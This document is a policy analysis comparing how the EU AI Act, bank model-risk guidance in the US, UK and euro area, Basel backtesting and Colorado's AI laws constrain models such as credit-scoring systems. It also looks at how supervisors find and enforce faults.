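Other accounts give the authorities less credit for the spread of European privacy law. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, argues that other countries adopted similar laws partly because public debate had moved towards stronger privacy, and partly because a single omnibus statute is easy to copy. An easily copied general law could spread quickly to countries without their own rules, but wide adoption would not show that countries enforce it well.

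The analogy with AI depends on whether a general AI law creates authorities as strong as those Newman studied. The Commission expected each member state to need only 1 to 25 full-time staff to supervise its proposed AI law, depending on what the state already had. At the time, data protection authorities usually had 20 to 60 staff in small member states and 150 to 250 in large ones. Even a privacy authority can be overstretched, as AWO found with Britain's Information Commissioner's Office. The European sequence also took roughly two decades, from the national laws of the 1970s to the 1995 directive.

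### Duties written before anyone has tested them

Lawmakers who pass a general law first have little experience of how its duties work on real systems, so they may settle for vague duties. The Commission's own reasoning gives grounds for this worry. It acknowledged that robust and representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, because there was little data and no proper monitoring system. It still proposed the same requirements for an AI safety component in a lift and a program that sorts job applicants, and left the detail to technical standards. A company that followed those standards would be legally presumed to have complied.

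Officials also left open how accurate, robust or transparent a system had to be, and gave this as an example of a question that authorities would settle case by case in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under supervision. Most providers outside product safety law would assess their own systems, even though the Commission thought independent assessment would protect fundamental rights more effectively. These providers would have a lot of room to interpret loose requirements in their own favor.

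An Ada Lovelace Institute critique of the draft Act traced some of its limitations to the EU's constitutional and internal market law, which encouraged drafters to reuse the existing product safety regime. That regime is better suited to products such as lifts than to decisions such as who gets a job interview. The critique still called the Act an excellent starting point for a broader approach.

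A general law can be clear about who must comply even if its standards are vague. The Commission considered letting companies use general criteria to decide whether their own systems were high-risk. It rejected this because companies would not know whether the law applied to them, and published a list of high-risk uses instead. An employer could therefore tell from the list that its hiring software was covered, even if nobody could yet say how accurate the software had to be.

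Starting with sector regulators does not guarantee precise duties either. The five non-binding principles in Britain's white paper were at least as loose as the Commission's requirements. Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, reports the institute's finding that policymakers have focused on principles, frameworks and voluntary commitments and paid far less attention to whether these can be put into practice. Lord Holmes has proposed an AI authority to co-ordinate Britain's regulators and look for gaps between them, but his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) describes the bill as principles-based "rather than prescriptive". The bill could fill many of the gaps in coverage and still leave an inspector without a clear test.

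A general law can become more precise after it passes, through technical standards and sector rules that use its definitions, as the Commission planned. That plan risks delay. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reported in August that the first major amendment to the AI Act had come into force. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties, so the authorities responsible for them will have to wait longer to learn which general requirements they can enforce.

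## The case that supervisory power matters more than order

Both earlier cases treat the order of the rules as a cause of strong or weak controls. A third view holds that the authority applying the rules matters more. On this view, a control is strong where an authority has legal backing for its demands, access to a firm's models and records, and enough trained staff to use that access, and the order mostly depends on which authorities already exist. US bank regulators could issue model guidance in 2011 because they already had examiners checking banks, while employers had no comparable supervisor to write rules for hiring software.

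### Two systems that borrow from each other

In a 2023 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Matt O'Shaughnessy compared the EU's draft AI Act with China's first algorithm rules and found that each used elements of the other's approach. The draft Act was a general law, but it only outlined its requirements and left standards bodies, regulators and courts to specify them for particular settings. China's rules were targeted, but they shared the algorithm registry.

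O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan concluded that neither approach is enough on its own. The better choice often depends on how quickly a government's legislature can act, how much power its sector regulators have, and whether those regulators coordinate. Sector regulators without money and technical staff will be "outmatched" by the companies they oversee. A general law has similar weaknesses, because national regulators may differ in capacity and an industry that dominates the standards bodies can write itself weak standards.

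The article was written before the AI Act passed, so it had no enforcement record against which to test these claims. It also argues that a single general law can reduce the gaps that overtaxed sector regulators leave, and that it lets a government concentrate limited resources on problems common to many industries, such as transparency. The power view has to account for these benefits, because they suggest that order may affect how much the same number of staff can do.

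Their account of China also shows that an authority can have great power over companies without a testable rule. Some Chinese requirements are so vague that they mainly shift power from companies to regulators, who can then demand whatever changes they want. Companies may well obey, but an outsider cannot check whether this reduces any particular risk.

### Guidance that firms cannot safely ignore

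The best later evidence comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals that bear on general-purpose models. The 20 jurisdictions include the EU but not the United States or China. Five of the documents dealt with financial services, and none of them created a statutory duty. The researchers still classed 15 of the 21 provisions in these five documents as enforceable, because the bodies that issued them have enforcement powers.

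They attribute this to the existing relationship between a financial regulator and its firms. The regulator already registers its firms and can ask about a neglected recommendation at the next supervisory meeting. The legal basis seemed to matter less. Israel's document came under anti-money-laundering law and the United Arab Emirates' under consumer protection, while India's had no enforceable provisions because an advisory committee wrote it. An expert who reviewed the Emirati material said that a licensed firm that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence.

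The classification records regulators' powers to respond to a breach, but the researchers did not count enforcement actions. South Korea's voluntary guidelines are among the four documents with enforceable provisions, yet they set no consequence for a firm that fails to report an AI incident.

The study also supports the claim that order is a by-product of existing institutions. The single-sector documents covered fields such as finance, online services and elections, where the state already had authorities or criminal laws. Of the 144 public bodies named in the documents, 113 existed before they had a role in AI. Schwab and colleagues found that 48 percent of all the bodies had enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 created for AI did. One of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill.

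Legal powers do not guarantee the capacity to use them. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a comparison of misinformation laws, reports almost no correlation between the strength of a government's formal powers and its general effectiveness (about −0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship). The study has no consistent data on regulators' staff, budgets or expertise, so it cannot show how much these contribute to enforcement. An authority must also act on what it finds, which Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors failed to do.

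### Who favours which order

Policy actors' preferences about order partly reflect their own positions. *Generalist and specialist roles of policy actors* (Trein, Lemke and Varone, 2026) analyses a survey of more than 190 organisations and individuals involved in AI policy in France, Germany and Switzerland. Respondents worked in banking, health, social welfare or AI policy itself. The researchers expected generalists, who are active in several policy fields, to favour a general law, and specialists, who work mostly in one field, to favour sector rules.

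The answers leaned that way. Public interest groups and trade unions were more likely to support encompassing regulation, while occupational groups and public administrations were more likely to favour sector rules. The two sides differed most over whether their own field should come under a broader AI framework. Support for this was markedly lower in fields with many specialists, such as health. Trein and colleagues call the evidence only "indicative". The sample is also small for these comparisons, averaging about 16 respondents per field in each country.

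An earlier conference version, Trein, Lemke and Varone's *General or Sectoral Regulation?*, also covered the United States. It reported that respondents who considered AI an important issue were less supportive of integrating the rules across fields. Trein and Varone's later *Policy Integration for Realists* (2026), which appears to use the same three-country survey, reports that many respondents thought an integrated approach was important. But most believed that a fully integrated framework could not feasibly be enforced and that sector policies were more realistic.

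If administrations prefer rules for the fields they already run, sector rules will tend to come first wherever such administrations are strong, which fits the by-product claim. But this preference is also a reason to treat officials' doubts with caution, since an agency that calls a general law unworkable may also be defending its own remit. The survey measured opinions, so it cannot show which order produced stronger controls.

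### When the law creates the authority

Supporters of a general law can reply that order helps determine who gets power and staff. Newman's history of privacy law is their best precedent, and the AI Act offers a newer one. The Act led to the EU's AI Office, one of the four AI-specific bodies with enforcement powers in Schwab and colleagues' study. It may also bring more staff than officials once expected. A German draft law proposed 100 posts for the national authority, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), four times the Commission's highest estimate for any member state.

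Sector rules can also create supervisory power. Colorado's 2021 insurance statute allows the insurance commissioner to examine and investigate how an insurer uses outside data, algorithms and predictive models.

In Europe, however, the general law has mostly given new duties to existing authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) covers the plans that 14 member states had made public by July 2025, some of them only drafts. Most relied on existing authorities. Five gave a role to a body that was new or had never had such responsibilities, and only Poland and Spain chose to create authorities dedicated to AI. *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński) describes Poland's new central regulator as a departure from almost every other member state's approach. Nine countries gave enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators (Cullen International, *National implementation of the EU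 AI Act*, 2026). In finance, the AI Act itself leaves oversight to the existing supervisors (CMS, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*).

The process has also been slow. Member states had to designate their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Some of the others may have chosen an authority without yet notifying the Commission.

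A government's choice of authority may affect how strictly AI rules are enforced. Pinto reports that a German draft law left out the data protection authorities, partly on the ground that their focus on fundamental rights could hold back innovation. The authorities called this a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". Nine of the 14 states in the study gave their data protection authorities a role. All of these states have the same AI Act, so whether it came before or after sector rules could not by itself explain a difference in enforcement between, say, German and Irish employers. Nobody can make that comparison until the postponed high-risk duties apply.

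The reply is most convincing for uses that had no supervisor, such as algorithms that set warehouse shifts, because a general law can create the rule and the supervisory power at the same time. It is much less convincing for banks, which already had powerful supervisors.

### Why comparing countries misleads

If countries with early sector rules turn out to have stronger controls, the rules may be the cause, or a strong supervisor may have both written them early and enforced them well. In the second case, the supervisor's strength is a confounder, meaning a shared cause of the early rules and the stronger controls. Banking is a clear example, because governments supervised banks closely for reasons unrelated to AI.

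Total findings or fines will also favour older rules, even if newer ones are stricter. Authorities have had more than twelve years to enforce the EU's rules on banks' internal models, but no time to enforce Colorado's general AI law. Comparing annual rates, or results after the same number of years in force, is fairer.

Much of the evidence is also private. The public has a count of AI findings at national banks because GAO asked for one. Colorado's insurance statute treats documents the regulator obtains under it as trade secrets, and the commissioner may publish the data only in aggregated or de-identified form. If a general law's enforcers publish their fines while a sector supervisor corrects firms privately, a count of public penalties will make the sector supervisor look weaker than it is.

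Broad country ratings do not solve these problems. Prabhakar and colleagues scored the written policies of eight jurisdictions but did not estimate how well authorities enforced them. National habits can also affect both the order and the strength of rules. *A question of style?* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) contrasts the EU's comprehensive framework with a piecemeal and largely voluntary federal approach in the United States.

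### Two closer comparisons

Two comparisons hold more of these factors constant. One is between euro-area banks and US banks. Bank supervisors in both places had rules or guidance on models long before any general AI law, so the sector and the order are the same. The legal force differs, because the EU's rules on internal models are binding and the US guidance never was.

The other comparison is within Colorado, where the legislature followed both orders. Insurers had their own AI statute five years before the current general law, while employers had no comparable state statute before the general law covered them. The two sets of rules will stay largely separate. An insurer that complies with the insurance statute will also count as complying with the general law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado repeals and replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

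The views predict different results:

| View | Euro-area and US banks | Colorado insurers and employers |
|---|---|---|
| Sector rules first | Similar controls, because both sets of supervisors started early and had years to learn | Insurers have more precise controls, and the rules for employers later borrow from them |
| General law first | Good controls inside banks in both places, with the gaps outside banking | Employees gain protection that no sector rule gave them, while insurers' controls change little |
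| Supervisory power | Firmer and longer-lasting controls in the euro area, where the rules are binding | Insurers' controls stay stronger even once both laws apply, because their supervisor can routinely demand evidence |

The bank comparison directly tests the effect of legal force, but it is a weaker test of staff and access, since supervisors in both places have plenty of each. If American controls proved just as strong as European ones, binding law would deserve less weight in the case for supervisory power. The European regulation covers models used to calculate capital, while the US guidance covered banks' models more broadly, so the comparison works best for tasks that both address, such as validation.

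Colorado's legislature assigned enforcement to different officials. The insurance commissioner oversees insurers. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the general law, the attorney general uses consumer protection law to enforce the duties of employers and other users of automated decision systems. The attorney general must also write rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027. Users must keep compliance records for at least three years, so there will be evidence to request, but insurers must also test their models for unfair discrimination.

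If insurers have stronger controls than other companies at first, that would fit both the sector-first view and the power view, because insurers had both the earlier rule and the specialised supervisor. A better test will be possible if the attorney general's office builds up expertise and enforces the general law for several years. If the gap then closes, the strength of the enforcer probably mattered more than the insurers' earlier rule. If the gap remains despite similar powers and staff, the earlier rule explains more of it. Until January 2027, only the text and timing of the two laws can be compared.

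## Which rules give a supervisor something to test

An examiner who can demand a bank's records still needs a rule to check them against. Applying several sets of rules to one model shows how much each lets the examiner test. Suppose a bank trains a program on its past loans to estimate how likely an applicant for a personal loan is to default, and approves or declines applications based on that estimate. The program combines hundreds of decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. Banks commonly use this method. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reported on workshops with 13 European banks, which mainly used models built from decision trees for AI credit scoring.

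### The American guidance of 2011

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, shaped how US banks checked their models until regulators replaced it in April 2026. It dealt with model risk, the harm that follows when a bank relies on a faulty model or uses a sound one for the wrong purpose.

The regulators expected the bank to list the scoring model in an inventory of every model in use, under development or recently retired. The entry would give the model's purpose, inputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations.

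Validators would also examine the model's conceptual soundness, or whether its design makes sense. They would ask why the developers chose each variable, whether the borrowers in the past loan data resemble current applicants, and how the model compares with other methods. Where appropriate, they would change the inputs slightly. If a small change in an applicant's income greatly changed the predicted risk, the model might be unstable.

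Once the model was in use, bank staff would monitor it by checking that the data were still accurate, logging every change to the code, and comparing the results with a benchmark such as credit bureau data. They would also study overrides, cases in which a loan officer reversed the model's decision. If overrides consistently led to better results, the model probably needed revising.

Outcomes analysis meant comparing a model's predictions with actual results, such as predicted and actual default rates among borrowers. Backtesting, one form of it, makes this comparison on data from a period not used to build the model.

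All of this depended on independent challenge. The regulators wrote that challengers need incentives, competence and influence, including enough authority inside the bank to get a model changed. People with no stake in a model's approval should generally validate it, though developers could do some of the testing if an independent party then reviewed their work critically.

An examiner could mark several of these expectations yes or no from the bank's own files. The files would show whether the scoring model is in the inventory and whether the bank reviewed it within the past year, as the regulators expected for every model. They would also show who validated the model and whether anyone acted on the problems the validators found.

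The guidance gave no figure for model accuracy. Each bank set its own limits on acceptable error, and the regulators expected it to adjust or rebuild a model whose results fell consistently outside them. A bank that ignored its own limits had clearly failed to follow the guidance. But a bank with loose limits would seldom breach them, so the examiner had to judge whether they were too loose. The examiner also had to judge whether the validation was rigorous enough, because the regulators asked only for rigour "commensurate" with the bank's use of models.

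### What Britain's principles add

The British text gives examiners more to look at. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out five principles. They cover the identification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and what to do when a model underperforms. The principles apply only to firms permitted to calculate their capital needs with internal models, so a small lender could use the same scoring model as a covered bank without being subject to them.

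A bank in scope must sort its models into tiers by importance and complexity and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole system. It must also assess itself against the principles at least once a year and draw up a plan to fix any shortcomings. The bank does not routinely send these documents to the authority but must be able to produce them on request. An examiner can therefore start from weaknesses the bank has already admitted.

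The principles also contain a test that an outsider could carry out, because the documentation must be detailed enough for an independent expert to replicate the model's parameter estimates and results. Validators and developers must have separate reporting lines, whereas the American regulators judged independence mainly by what validators did. The British text is looser on timing, since the bank decides how often to revalidate the scoring model based on the model's tier, with no annual minimum.

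The bank's board, not the authority, sets the thresholds for acceptable model performance. If a model falls below them, the bank can adjust its results, limit its use, recalibrate it or rebuild it. If the bank repeatedly adjusts for the same weakness, it should ask whether the design is flawed. As in the United States, an examiner can test whether the bank followed its thresholds but has to argue about whether they were right.

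### The ECB's guide and machine learning

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Its guide to internal models is relevant if the bank also uses the scoring model's default estimates to calculate its capital. Banks often use the same model for both purposes, because EU rules expect them to use the ratings behind their capital figures in everyday lending. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a consultancy's summary, notes that a bank needs three years of prior use for approval.

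The guide explains how the ECB interprets the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation (ECB, 2025). It is not binding. According to PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026), a bank's departure from a guide should not by itself bring a supervisory reaction. But the bank still has to satisfy the regulation, and it needs the ECB's permission to use its model to calculate capital requirements. This lets the ECB refuse a model, and neither the American guidance nor the British principles include a similar permission requirement.

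In July 2025 the ECB added its first section on machine learning. iason's *Argo* (2025), a risk consultancy's magazine, describes several expectations that an examiner could mark as met or not met:

- The documentation must record the settings the developers chose, the random seeds (the numbers that start the random parts of training) and, where relevant, the order of the training data. With these, an examiner could retrain the scoring model and see whether the same model comes out.
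- The bank must test the model on loans it did not see in training and on loans from a different period.
- The bank must check at least once a year whether the tools it uses to explain the model are adequate.
- The first move from a mainly traditional method to a mainly machine-learning one should count as a material change, which needs the ECB's permission.

Other expectations depend on judgement. The bank must justify using a more complex model by its better performance, but the ECB does not say how much better the performance must be. The bank must also be able to explain the model's results. In the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), most banks said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, while some could name only the main factors behind a result. The banks did not agree on what "explainability" means.

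EU rules are more exact about what a scoring model must predict. Management Solutions reports that a borrower is in default on the 91st day a payment is late, if the overdue amount is large enough to count. With that definition, a supervisor can compare a model's predicted default rate with the actual rate. The most important rating systems must undergo full validation at least every three years and a lighter review every year.

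### Backtesting, a test a bank can fail by counting

The most testable control in the field applies to market-risk models, which estimate how much a bank could lose on its trading. The standard comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees on capital rules for banks worldwide. Each day, the model produces a figure, called the 99% value at risk, that the bank's losses should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is a breach. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, a correct model should average 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 breaches.

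A correct model can also show more than that by bad luck. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* breaches is

C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The formula gives 8.1 percent for no breaches, 20.5 percent for one, 25.7 for two, 21.5 for three and 13.4 for four. These add up to 89.2 percent. The chance of five or more breaches is therefore 10.8 percent, or about one year in nine. The chance of ten or more is about 0.025 percent, or one year in 4,000.

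The Basel Committee divides the results into three zones. The multiplier in the table scales the main part of the capital requirement that the bank's model calculates for market risk. The last column is for a model that understates risk, so that breaches occur on 2 percent of days instead of 1 percent.

| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance for a correct model | Chance for the faulty model |
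|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 44% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.025% | 3% |

A bank in the red zone therefore has a multiplier one third higher than a bank in the green zone. An outsider with the daily figures could work out the zone without knowing the model's design. The Basel Committee also makes the count harder to dispute by requiring two versions, one based on the bank's actual trading results and one on the results it would have had if its positions had stayed the same overnight. The higher count determines the zone.

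Even this test can give the wrong result. The faulty model stays in the green zone in 44 percent of years, while a correct one lands in amber about one year in nine. The Committee accepts that accurate models can produce amber results but considers inaccurate models the more likely source. Real losses also tend to cluster in turbulent markets, which the formula does not account for. In 2011 the American regulators advised banks to look for such clusters as well as counting breaches.

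These multipliers belong to the current Basel standard, which took effect on 1 January 2023, but a Basel standard binds banks only where national or EU law adopts it. The EU had already postponed its version of the new market-risk rules to 2026, and the ECB (2025) reported a plan to delay them again, to early 2027. EU banks therefore still use the older multiplier, which starts at 3 and rises to 4. Both versions raise the multiplier by one third for a bank in the red zone.

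Nobody has written an equivalent test for loan applicants, partly because it would work much less well. Suppose the scoring model gives each of 5,000 borrowers a 2 percent chance of defaulting within a year, so the bank should expect 100 defaults. If the model were correct and borrowers defaulted independently, between about 81 and 119 would default in 95 percent of years. But many borrowers lose their jobs at the same time in a recession, so defaults could fall far outside that range even if the model is right over the long run. The supervisor also gets one result a year instead of 250, and nobody learns whether the applicants the bank turned down would have repaid.

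In 2011, American regulators recognised the problem of long forecasts and advised banks to watch early warning measures soon after launching a model, as well as backtesting it over the full forecast period. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the bank to choose the measures and decide which results are a concern.

### Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a bank that builds a credit-scoring model for its own lending counts as the model's provider. It will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15 from 2 December 2027.

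| Article | Duty | What an outsider can mark yes or no | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Whether the provider set its test measures and thresholds before testing | The thresholds, and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; look for bias | Whether the provider examined the data for bias | How representative is enough |
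| 11, documentation | Prepare a technical file before sale or use and keep it up to date | Whether each required item is in the file | How much detail to give, within limits |
| 12, records | Build the system to log events automatically | Whether it keeps a log | Which events are relevant, for most uses |
| 13, transparency | Supply instructions covering accuracy, limits and risks | Whether the instructions contain them | How easy the output must be to interpret |
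| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Whether a person can override or stop it | How closely people supervise it |
| 15, accuracy and security | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Whether the provider has declared its accuracy | What level is appropriate |

None of these articles sets a minimum accuracy, a maximum error rate or a limit on differences between groups of applicants. Article 9 comes closest by requiring providers to test systems against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance. A supervisor could check that the bank chose its threshold before seeing the results, which makes it harder to lower it afterwards. But the bank still chooses the threshold, as it did under SR 11-7.

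The Act's specific numerical requirements mostly concern records. A provider must keep the technical file for ten years and the logs under its control for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, at least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. A supervisor can test this control over a decision, but it does not apply to credit.

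The Act also relies on older banking rules for part of what it will require of the scoring model. Article 17 requires a provider to have a quality management system covering how it designs, tests and documents its AI. A bank meets most of this duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, but the Act still requires it to provide for risk management, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents.

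### Who checks the provider's work

Most providers of listed high-risk systems will carry out their own conformity assessment, which the Act calls internal control. The bank checks that its quality management system meets the Act, compares the technical file with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. No outside body has to examine the scoring model before the bank uses it.

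The Act treats biometric systems more strictly. Their providers must use an independent assessor, called a notified body, unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. AI inside products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, goes through that check.

Authorities can later examine a listed system and demand its technical file and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. National financial supervisors do this for credit scoring, and one official quoted in Eurofi's *How will AI transform financial services* (2025) described the task as particularly demanding. The ECB told banks in its workshops that it will not assess whether they comply with the AI Act, because it is not the responsible authority. One supervisor may therefore examine a scoring model's capital estimates while another examines how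 the model treats applicants.

The banks' preparations show how much depends on self-assessment. Eight of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops had already assessed their AI systems against the Act. Most of those eight relied on the developers' answers or on whether the bank's policies mentioned the requirements. The banks were also unsure which models the Act covers. Singh and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that it was still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI. This much older statistical method turns a weighted sum of an applicant's details into a probability. If the Act doesn't cover it, a bank could avoid Articles 9 to 15 by using this simpler model for the same decisions.

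### Whether the sector texts are more precise

The scoring model only partly bears out the claim that sector regulators write more precise rules than legislatures do.

| Text | Must validators be independent of developers? | Fixed interval for checks | Who sets the pass mark | Outside approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US, 2011–2026) | Generally | At least yearly | The bank | No |
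| British principles | Yes, with separate reporting lines | Yearly self-assessment; validation varies by tier | The bank's board | No |
| EU capital rules and ECB guide | Yes | Yearly review; full validation every three years for major systems | Mostly the bank, subject to the ECB's approval | Yes, for use in capital calculations |
| AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 | No such requirement | None | The provider | No, for credit scoring |

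The banking texts are more precise than the AI Act about who should check a model and when. A bank examiner can test whether the validator helped build the scoring model, but the AI Act gives supervisors nothing similar to test. This is an advantage for the banking texts because a provider's own developers have an interest in finding that their system complies.

SR 11-7 and the British principles let the bank decide how good its model has to be, much as the AI Act leaves this to the provider. Only backtesting gives every bank the same pass mark. It works because trading produces a result every day that can be checked arithmetically against the model's forecast. Sector knowledge helped the Basel Committee write this test, but it has not produced one for consumer credit. Legal form matters too, since the AI Act's loosely worded duties will bind providers, whereas SR 11-7's more specific expectations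 never bound banks.

The texts also protect different people. The American regulators defined model risk by its consequences for the bank, such as financial loss, poor decisions or damage to its reputation. A scoring model that predicted repayment well but was unfair to one group of applicants could pass most of the checks in SR 11-7, although it might still break fair lending law. Under the British principles, which go a little further, banks should ensure that development data contain no inappropriate bias. The AI Act covers applicants' fundamental rights directly, but it does not specify how much difference between groups is too much.

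A precise rule can therefore lead a supervisor to test the wrong thing. The banking texts give a supervisor more to work with if the danger is that a bank will fail because its models understate losses. The AI Act's requirements are more relevant to the danger that a bank will wrongly refuse people loans, but the Act offers few ways to judge whether a bank has met them.

### The standards that could supply the numbers

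The AI Act may become more precise through harmonised standards, the technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers need not follow them, and those that do are legally presumed to comply only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. A supervisor could then compare the scoring model's file with a detailed standard instead of the word "appropriate".

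In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, by April 2025. They missed the deadline. In October 2025 a draft on quality management was the first of these standards released for public comment, and the two bodies adopted special measures meant to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. The Commission cited the delay as a reason when it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. If the standards bodies do not produce the standards, the Commission can write its own common specifications, which create the same presumption.

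Even finished standards may set few minimum scores. A single standard for lending, recruitment and education can prescribe how to measure accuracy and what to record, but it can hardly set one required level of accuracy, because errors do different harm in each field and some outcomes are much easier to predict than others. A quality management standard mostly describes procedures, as SR 11-7 did, so a supervisor could more easily use it to check whether a provider followed the right steps than whether its system is good enough.

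A numerical limit for credit scoring is more likely to come from a standard or guideline written for lenders. Bank supervisors are well placed to help write it, since they already have a fixed definition of default and can compare borrowers' actual defaults with the banks' estimates.

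## What bank supervisors found and enforced

The banking texts leave many judgements to examiners, so their strength depends partly on what examiners found and what they required banks to do about it. The fullest record comes from the ECB, which investigated banks' internal models between 2016 and 2021 and published the totals. American supervisors have published much less.

### From a finding to a fine

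American examiners record a serious fault as a "matter requiring attention", a written notice to the bank's board. Under *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), each notice covers one concern. The examiner explains its root cause and possible consequences, states what the bank must correct, and records who at the bank will do it and by when. A bank that cannot commit to a plan during the examination has 30 days to do so. Examiners review progress every quarter. They must close the matter once they have confirmed that the correction works, and may not wait to see whether it lasts.

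If the bank misses its deadline, the OCC can escalate. The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) describes the usual sequence, which starts with a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that normally stays private. The next step is a cease-and-desist order, which the OCC generally publishes. A federal court can enforce the order, a breach can bring fines, and a wilful breach is a ground for closing the bank through receivership. The OCC can skip steps when circumstances warrant.

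The ECB enforces its findings in fewer steps. Its investigators grade each finding about an internal model from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high), and the ECB then issues a legally binding decision. The decision can impose an obligation to correct a problem by a deadline, or a limitation that restricts the model's use or raises the capital figure it produces until the bank has made the correction. A bank that ignores either can lose permission to use the model. The ECB can also add non-binding recommendations.

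Supervisors rely less on fines when overseeing models, because a limitation on a model already requires the bank to hold more capital. According to ECB figures, most of the euro-area cases that ended in penalties in 2025 concerned internal governance, although a significant number concerned capital requirements and large exposures.

### Why guidance alone cannot support an order

American regulators cannot start this sequence by citing a breach of guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), which is binding on the agency, bars its examiners from criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, even in a confidential notice. It also bars the agency from taking enforcement action on that basis. The OCC adopted a matching rule, and its *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) explains that a criticism should identify a specific practice that could harm the bank's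 safety, harm consumers or cause a breach of law.

If a bank never had independent staff check the loan-scoring model described in the previous section, an examiner could write that no independent staff had tested a model that decides much of the bank's lending, that losses could follow, and that the bank must have it tested. The examiner could cite SR 11-7, the model guidance then in force, as an example of sound practice, but could not write that the bank had violated it.

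The 2021 rules therefore limited the reasons an examiner could give for a finding without stopping them from acting early. In a 2018 petition, bank trade groups had asked the agencies to go further and confine findings to breaches of law and "demonstrably" unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies refused, arguing that catching a poor practice before it becomes a violation protects both the public and the bank.

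In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, moved much closer to the petitioners' position. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises their joint rule, which took effect on 2 November. A practice now counts as unsafe or unsound only if it is imprudent and either is likely to cause material harm to the bank's financial condition or the deposit insurance fund, or has already materially harmed the bank. An examiner can issue a matter requiring attention only for an actual breach of banking law, material harm that has already occurred, or an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause such harm.

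A weakness that does not meet this test can only be a "supervisory observation". Examiners may not ask the bank to act on an observation, track whether it does, or escalate the matter solely because the bank ignored it.

The rule also narrows the exception for unsafe or unsound practices in the April 2026 model guidance. Failing to validate a model is a process failure that can exist before any loss occurs, and the OCC now directs examiners to prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

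Some of the 36 commenters objected that a supervisor who waits until harm is likely will often act too late, and that weak policies can be an early sign of financial trouble (Federal Register, 2026). The agencies replied that this did not match their supervisory experience, and that examiners could still raise such weaknesses as observations. They cited the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to focus on material financial risks. However, the bank's supervisors had spotted many of its problems but failed to escalate them, so the case supports firmer follow-up at least as well as it supports a narrower list of findings.

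Examiners have a separate way to act on a scoring model that illegally discriminates. They can issue a notice if a breach of banking law has a clear and more than minimal effect on customers, even if the bank loses nothing. However, the breach must already have happened.

### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's trading losses of 2012 are the best-known case in which a faulty model led American supervisors to issue public orders and impose fines. A unit of the bank's Chief Investment Office had built up such large positions in credit derivatives that other traders nicknamed the London trader behind them the London Whale. In January 2012 the positions pushed the unit over its limit on value at risk, the estimate of trading losses that supervisors also use in backtesting. The bank then adopted a new model that cut the unit's reported value at risk by about half, which ended the breach.

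JPMorgan's internal review, published in January 2013, found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in partly by copying and pasting. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, so the spreadsheet probably showed about half the true volatility. The bank's model reviewers had noticed the manual process and approved the model anyway. The positions lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

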